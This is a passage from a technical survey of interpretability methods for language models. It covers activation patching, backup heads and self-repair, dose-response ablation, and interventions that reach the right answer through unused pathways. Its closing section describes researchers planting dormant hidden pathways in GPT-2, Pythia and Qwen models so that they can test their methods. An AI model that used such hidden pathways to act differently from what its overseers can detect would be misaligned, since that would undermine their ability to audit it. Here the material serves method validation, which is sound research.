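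| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, pick up these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
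| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Have a larger direct effect when the name movers are missing |

The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues applied each head's value-output path to the residual stream at a name and converted the result into token scores. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

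The S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend by changing their queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this route, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. When the other prompt had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same subject but the two names were swapped in the first clause, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". These heads therefore transmit both the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more.

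Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. To their surprise, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, other heads had become the main direct contributors, and negative name mover 10.7 now helped the right answer. They labelled eight of these heads as backups, using an admittedly arbitrary threshold of a 2 percent effect. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. The others include heads that copy both names equally and one that favours "John". A search that patched one head at a time in the intact model could easily have missed these backups.

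This explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When "Mary had a good day" was inserted between the two clauses, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. Inserting a sentence about John instead did not raise the error rate.

The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would break this match and found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original effect. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model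 unable to do the task.

Zhang and colleagues, who had found that the circuit reproduces few of the model's errors, later added 63 combinations of head and position to it. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14 to 75 percent and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for individual prompts with a method that needs no patching. The circuit depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, but more on small differences in wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Averaging over many prompts can therefore mix several mechanisms into one diagram.

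### Interactions between heads

The gates show that noising and denoising can disagree in principle. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how they are related:

effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. Computing it takes the output of four runs:

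interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

In the Eiffel example, the interaction is 3 − (−1) − 1 + (−5) = −2. Noising lowered the logit difference by 2, and denoising raised it by 4. The interaction is 1 for a head in the AND gate, −1 for a head in the OR gate, and 0 when effects are additive.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Denoising name mover 9.9 changed the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head, while noising it changed the difference by only 0.294. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising. A researcher who used only noising would have missed most of these backup heads and underrated 9.9.

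Denoising missed a different group. Noising placed all nine of the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising placed only one of them there. This makes sense because the corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a signal about where to look can't lead the name movers to "Mary", but a restored name mover can write "Mary" directly into the output.

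The two methods agree better when the prompts are more similar. The rank correlation between the methods was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only exchanged the names, compared with 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. However, with exchanged names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. The effects agree partly because the prompt pair no longer tests whether the model notices a repetition.

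Patching several heads together adds interactions among them, so their separate effects need not add up to the joint effect. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Patching the other 118 heads reduced the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, which means they had been helping the model. Patching them increased the difference by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched, because they had then been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

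The same measurements cast some doubt on the label "backup". Head 10.2 fits the label well, because its effect under noising grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed. But the effect hardly changed for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the heads that most resemble name movers. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect after a mean ablation, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects using activations from particular prompts.

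### How the corruption and the metric change the result

In 2023 there was no agreed way to corrupt a prompt. Some researchers replaced words, as in the examples so far. Others followed a study of factual recall by Meng and colleagues and added random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, using only denoising and models of up to six billion parameters. When they patched groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while word replacement produced a peak only a half to a fifth as high. The choice of corruption method could therefore change whether a researcher concluded that the middle layers were special.

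Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model in a state that never arose in training. On the indirect-object task, the name-mover heads normally give the right name an attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend just as strongly to the name that was now correct, while adding noise to the second "John" made them split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after word replacement but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement wherever suitable words exist.

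The choice of words to corrupt also affects the results. Experiments that corrupted the second "John" detected at most one of the three name movers, while almost all of those that corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" detected all three. Corrupting the repeated name mainly tests how the model determines which name to give, while corrupting both names in the first clause tests where it processes the names themselves.

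The choice of metric can also hide a component. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With word replacement, they detected both negative name movers using the logit difference, but missed head 11.10 using the probability of the right name. That probability was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head could barely lower it further. When they replaced all three names, it fell to 0.0005, and they missed both heads using probability.

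Patching neighbouring layers together raises the problem of interactions again. For MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak from patching 3, 5 or 10 layers at once was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A high peak for a group of layers doesn't necessarily mean that any one of them is important alone.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs shared standards for checking such experiments. For activation patching, they advise using several sets of prompts and tracking how the results vary. They also warn that the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. They propose a platform where researchers would collect replications, criticisms and negative results, then develop guidelines from them. Varying the prompts would have exposed the missing name movers in Zhang and Nanda's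 experiments, but not necessarily the discrepancy for head 9.9. That head's measured importance changes almost ninefold on the same prompts, depending on whether the researcher tries to restore the behaviour or break it.

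## Why the damage from an ablation can misstate a component's contribution

When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that copy the right name, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell by only 5 percent. That drop shows how well the model performed without the heads, but finding how much they had been contributing requires another measurement.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Just before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, a step called normalisation. If that number stays fixed, each logit is the sum of what each component added to it. A head's direct effect is its term in that sum, and its total effect is the change in the output when a researcher alters the head and all later layers recompute their outputs.

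Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If no other component responds, ablating the head should lower that logit by 0.5. Self-repair is the actual change minus this expected change. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other components made up 0.3 of the loss. If it falls by 0.9, the same subtraction gives −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head.

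The direct effect also leaves out part of a head's contribution. It measures only what the head adds directly to the answer's score, but the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit matter because they change where other heads attend.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In each run they replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they took replacements from 15 other prompts. They then computed every layer's direct effect with and without the ablation to see which later layers had changed.

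"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected a reduction at least that large, since the damage could also spread to later layers. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads. For ablations in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variance in compensation, but even there it was incomplete.

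Attention layers produced only part of the compensation. In the intact model, late MLP layers often lower the logit of the leading token. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLP layers lowered its logit less. By layer 23, this effect accounted for almost all of the compensation.

McGrath and colleagues use toy models to distinguish this erasure from a true backup. The table shows how much a head and one later component each add to the right answer's logit. The head has a direct effect of 0.5.

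| Case | Run | Head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | intact | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Erasure | head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | intact | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup | head ablated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The damage from the ablation is 0.2 in both cases, and the self-repair is 0.3. Under erasure, 0.2 correctly measures the difference the head makes in the intact model, because the later component always cancels the other 0.3. With a backup, the intact model gets the full 0.5 from the head, and 0.2 measures only the part of that contribution the backup doesn't replace.

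Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. But the Chinchilla model also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would encourage backups in the same way.

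### Neurons, normalisation and unfinished work

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

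They also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later head or MLP layer could respond. The cause was the final normalisation. If S is the number the model divides by in the intact run and S′ the number in the ablated run, then for such a head

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the vocabulary average and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If removing the head shortens the residual stream by about 2 percent, S/S′ is 1.02, and the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The drop is 0.29 smaller than the direct effect, which is almost all of the 0.3 in the earlier example, even though no component has responded to the removal. Rescaling affects the logit difference less. If "Paris" has a logit of 15 and "Rome" has one of 12, the same rescaling adds only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06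 to the difference.

The stream tends to shrink because a head that supports the likely answer usually writes in the same direction as other components. Rushing and Nanda picked one head in Pythia-160M as a clear example. For that head, S exceeded S′ on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average, and they advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

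Another part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons that had been lowering the right token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons that responded varied from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

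Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many components each reduce whatever error remains in the prediction. Several heads can copy a name, and the earliest one to detect that a name is needed copies it, leaving little error for the others to reduce. If a researcher removes that head, a later one copies the name instead. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on some other texts, and start copying on the indirect-object task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, the model does not seem to compensate at all for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, which counts against the hypothesis, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

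### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation because it has so many partial causes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that it does. They note that an ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the component's signal and without it. This comparison can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or has been responding in proportion to it all along. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the signal by degrees.

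In one experiment, researchers asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a core of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

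Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m as the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a, Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

λ is called the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, which favours neither verdict. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, so zero, mean and resample ablation each apply some dose, but its size and sign depend on the data. For example, zero-ablating the 5 + s head gives a dose of −5 when s is +1 and +5 when s is −1, far outside the −1 to 1 range that real texts cover.

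Next they examined later units, which they call directions: single MLP neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and a few combinations of these. They selected ones whose output raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". With the core at a given dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The amount by which this reduced the preference for the correct verdict is the direction's contribution, E. It is negative if the direction had been opposing the verdict. For direction r, they propose that

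E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is what the direction contributes when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and γ_r is how strongly that signal changes its contribution. A counterweight is a direction with a negative γ_r, and a relay is one with a positive γ_r.

For one neuron in the Qwen model, own_r is about −1.79 and γ_r about −1.16, so its contribution in the intact model is about −2.95, which works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 the contribution is −1.79, still against the verdict, because the core's signal no longer makes the neuron subtract an extra 1.16. A study that compared only these two states would report 1.16 logits of repair, even though the neuron does not replace any of the core's contribution. This is the erasure case of the earlier table, with a background contribution added.

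Of the 81 directions after the core, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two intermediate ones, where the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Slopes also tended to be steeper where a direction's input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes, which suggests that the slopes come from the trained network rather than the intervention.

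They then tried the method on attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The intervention could reach ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. The other negative name mover, 11.10, responded along a curve, which became nearly straight when they controlled 10.7 together with the core. The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded, although Wang and colleagues had labelled both as backups. For 10.1, this agrees with Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that its effect barely changed when the name movers were removed.

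### What the dose experiments leave of the earlier accounts

The word "law" is a little strong, because the 68 directions were counted for having a measurable slope, not for fitting a straight line better than other shapes. Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve through the same three points predicted the intermediate doses better than the line did. Their data support a gradual, nearly straight response between −1 and 1, which is evidence against a component that stays idle until the signal has gone. Beyond −1 the response levels off, and zero ablation often falls outside the range where the line holds.

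The evidence is also narrow. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task with a one-token answer, the core units are MLP neurons, and the later directions had recognisable vocabulary. Some of those directions were single output channels of attention heads, but Ahmad and colleagues tested whole heads only in GPT-2 small, where the intervention could reach ten heads. They acknowledge that they can't rule out components that the core doesn't affect in the intact model and that become active only after an ablation.

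Their account fits the erasing MLP layers and neurons of the earlier studies very well, since "erasing" and "counterweight" describe the same behaviour. It does not replace the explanation from normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5 percent of the response in the three neurons they checked, but they changed the core's signal without deleting anything, and deletion is what usually shortens the residual stream. They say that the check does not carry over to deletions.

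The disagreement about backup heads is partly about how to describe what they do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the three name movers are removed. One can describe this as the backups compensating for the loss, or as the name movers having suppressed them by 1.11. The two descriptions imply different results only at intermediate doses of ablation, where five of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues list as backups responded gradually.

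Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from known suppressors. They ablated heads that attend to the right name on the indirect-object task and divided the repair among copy-suppression heads (which, like the negative name movers, lower the score of the name the model is about to predict), all other components, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 logits came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components, and most of the small remainder from normalisation. The known suppression heads therefore account for only about a third of the repair. The 0.51 is not an estimate of true backup, because it includes MLP layers that may have been erasing the answer.

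It is less clear why training would produce components that oppose the right answer. Gupta and colleagues computed the logit difference from the residual stream after each layer in six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, it rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. They suggest that suppression corrects this overshoot. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but nobody has yet intervened on one to see whether that affects the other.

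### Training a model so that ablations do more damage

One way to keep compensation from hiding what a head does is to train models that compensate less. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) trained two small transformers, each with six layers of six heads. In one, every layer was trained to predict the next token and received its own training signal, while in the other only the last layer did. Kerce reasoned that giving each layer its own target should reduce how much of its work later layers duplicate.

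Ablating two heads that track names and other entities lowered the probability of correct capitalisation by 11.4 percentage points in the model with per-layer training and by 2.1 points in the control. Ablating two other heads lowered the probability of the right answer on a pronoun task by 2.0 points in the model with per-layer training and by 0.3 points in the control. On a set of harder pronoun puzzles, ablation raised the probability of the right answer by 1.15 points in the model with per-layer training and by 0.05 points in the control.

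Kerce summarises these results as effects 5 to 23 times larger, but they come from 8, 16 and 50 test cases respectively. The factor of 23 is for the puzzles, where the 95 percent interval for the larger effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 points and so includes zero. The spread across cases did differ clearly on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 6.32 points against 0.63. The gap may also have arisen because Kerce ablated the same numbered heads in both models, and separately trained models need not put a function in the same place. The control may have relied on other heads for capitalisation instead of repairing the damage, and total effects alone can't distinguish the two. Both models also have an unusual architecture that keeps token identity apart from context and were trained on simple instructional texts, so the result may not carry over to standard models.

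### What a small effect can and cannot mean

A small total effect shows that, on the prompts tested and with the replacement used, the model can do nearly as well without the head. That may be enough for someone who wants to delete heads to save computation. But a small effect does not show that the head writes nothing relevant to the answer, or that the intact model gets the answer from somewhere else.

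Removing the same direct contribution can do different amounts of damage in models of the same family. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the logit difference ended up about 0.05 higher than before the ablation, although the ablated heads had been supporting the right name. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it fell by about 0.38. The larger model still showed compensation. In a related test with a somewhat larger ablation, holding the most responsive heads at their normal outputs increased the drop in the logit difference from 0.58 to 0.88.

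Holding later components fixed in this way is a useful check when an ablation has a small effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, but keeping the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered it by another 0.57. A researcher can also compute the ablated head's direct effect, and check which later components change and whether they were opposing the answer before the ablation.

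Large ablation effects are easier to trust. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete and that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the most important heads tend to stand out even when an ablation understates their contribution. Researchers are most likely to misjudge heads near the threshold they set for including a head in a circuit.

Dormant backups are the hardest case because they may have no direct effect to measure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. No ranking based on those measurements can separate them. A researcher can tell them apart only by removing the main heads and then ablating each candidate again.

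## Interventions that produce the right answer by a path the model does not use

When backup heads take over from ablated name mover heads, GPT-2 small still gives the expected answer, but it reaches that answer differently than the intact model does. Patching can mislead in a similar way if it changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" by activating a computation that no ordinary prompt triggers.

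When researchers use an intervention to draw conclusions about the intact model, they assume the model could plausibly be in the altered internal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that researchers often don't test this assumption. Zero ablation obviously risks violating it, but copying values from a real run can violate it too. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods on real networks: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a sparse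 autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned part of the state. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

### A dormant pathway in three neurons

Researchers often want to know which part of an activation matters, so they patch a single direction within it. Let v be a vector of length 1, h the activation in the current run and h′ the activation from the other run. Then

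patched activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

The patch leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. A popular way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch produces the desired answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. They call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

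The table shows what happens when values from a run on 5 replace values in a run on 1.

| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v·h′ is 5/√2 and v·h is 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The two runs differ along v only because h₁ differs, but v has equal components along h₁ and h₂, so the patch also raises h₂ to 2. No input produces that value, and it adds the missing 4 to the output. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

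Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The layer 8 MLP contributes little to this task. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which use the S-inhibition heads' signal about name position. The MLP projects its 3,072 hidden activations down to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space cannot affect anything later in the model.

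They used DAS to find one direction in these hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. When this figure is above 100 percent, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Patch at the last position | MLP hidden activations | Residual stream |
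|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly shifted the output toward the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every direction in the stream is visible to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if it did not affect the queries of the three name-mover heads. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the patch does not depend on anything the layer learned.

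In GPT-2 XL, patching along certain MLP directions changed the model's answer about a fact, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the part of each direction that does not affect the MLP's output eliminated the effect, as did patching the whole activation.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Natural states vary in directions that do not affect the next layer, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the toy network, h₃ corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). This is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching along the second vector alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the only direction that both sides consider faithful fails the test.

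This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale what remains of a direction to length 1, which makes the patched state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5. This removes the discrepancy, though Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase it. The test is still uninformative in the toy network, because the supposedly illusory direction now passes too. With a single output, the part of any direction that affects the output is a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2 small's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test can be informative there.

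Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They warn that a percentage drop in logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7 percent drop is roughly 1.6 logits, which is substantial for one component.

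Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have been fitted only to produce one particular answer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined them for the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It states that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

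The remaining disagreement is partly about how to divide up a network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. The MLP in GPT-2 small might likewise contain two signals about name position that cancel. They find this unlikely, because cancelling signals would have to exist in almost every MLP between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues regard such findings as facts about how the network represents information. But if the signals always cancel on natural inputs, they don't help the intact model choose a name, and a successful patch along one of them is poor evidence of how it chooses.

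### Training the patch to succeed

Intervening on the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7 percent, while intervening on the whole state, which contains that direction, lowered it by only 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such an excess comes largely from the training objective, though many researchers would take it as a sign that the direction isolates the signal more cleanly.

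They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. The toy network is linear, so the sum is exact for changes of any size. Patching from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4 along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), raises it by 4 along h₃, and lowers it by 4 along the remaining direction, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0). The total is 4, the same as the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

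Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. To the same approximation, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

and the largest possible change is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). In the toy network, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1), so this maximum is about 8.3. A search that always rewards a larger effect would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, even though patching the whole state gives 5.

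The usual DAS objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error that rewards matching a target, the effect of replacing the entire input. In fourteen models, they tested both objectives on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the target effect. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the target with cross-entropy, depending on the model, and typically within 3 percent of the target with the squared error.

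In six models of up to about one billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. Much of this excess effect ran through attention. On a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at a verb in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the direction DAS learned produced 86 percent. Patching the learned direction can make later heads attend more to the verb than they do when its state is natural. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run, nearly all of the excess at the verb disappeared. Across all sites, holding the patterns fixed removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of the effect of patching whole states.

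### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state does not always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call this departure from natural states divergence, and consider it harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computation. For example, adding (0, −1, 2) to the toy network's hidden values never changes the output. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the intervention.

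Their example is a circuit that receives four numbers (a, b, c, d) and has three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The circuit assigns the input to class A if the sum of the units is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

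| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered (0, 0, 1, 0): (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered (0, 0, 1, 1): (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states count as class A, so the intervention appears to work every time. But the state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) counts as class A only because of u₃, which is 0 for every natural state.

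A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third class, C, and a number representing context. The same altered state belongs to class A when that number is below 0.75 and to class C when it is higher. Natural states never reach class C while the number is below 1. Tests in only a few contexts could miss this effect of the intervention.

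Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway does not matter if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, but it undermines the claim that the model normally uses that direction. Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by penalising it during training. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

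### Planting hidden pathways

To test such a method, researchers need to know which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made sure they knew by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose either a verb that agreed with its subject or the pronoun, "he" or "she", for a person mentioned earlier.

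Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP layer. Liu and Chen set its threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so it stayed inactive on those prompts and the models' answers did not change. An intervention could still push the state past the threshold. In some versions, the pathway wrote directly to the residual stream, while in others it drove one existing neuron or 64. In the hardest version, it drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

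Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but stopped producing it when the planted pathways were switched off.

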